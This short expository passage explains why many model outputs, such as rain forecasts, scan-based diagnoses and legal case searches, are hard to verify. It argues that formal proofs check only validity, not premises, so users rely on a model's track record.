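Checking conclusions works best when a solution is hard to find but easy to check, as with many mathematical proofs. Most forecasts, diagnoses and judgements of relevance are not like this.

We can check a rain forecast by waiting to see whether it rains, but by then it is too late to decide whether to take an umbrella. One dry day also doesn't show that a forecast of a 70% chance of rain was wrong. A biopsy can confirm a diagnosis from a scan, but doctors may be using the scan to avoid unnecessary biopsies. If a lawyer uses a model to find the past cases that matter most to a lawsuit, she can confirm that each case exists and matches the model's description. To find out whether the model missed a more important one, she would have to repeat much of the search.

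A formal proof can't close this gap, because it only establishes that a conclusion follows from its premises. Lean can confirm that if a patient has certain symptoms, and everyone with those symptoms has a particular disease, then she has the disease. But it can't confirm either premise, and the second usually has exceptions. Programs can check parts of such conclusions, like whether a dose is within the permitted range. For the rest, users have to rely on evidence about the model's learned pattern, such as how often it has been right in similar cases.
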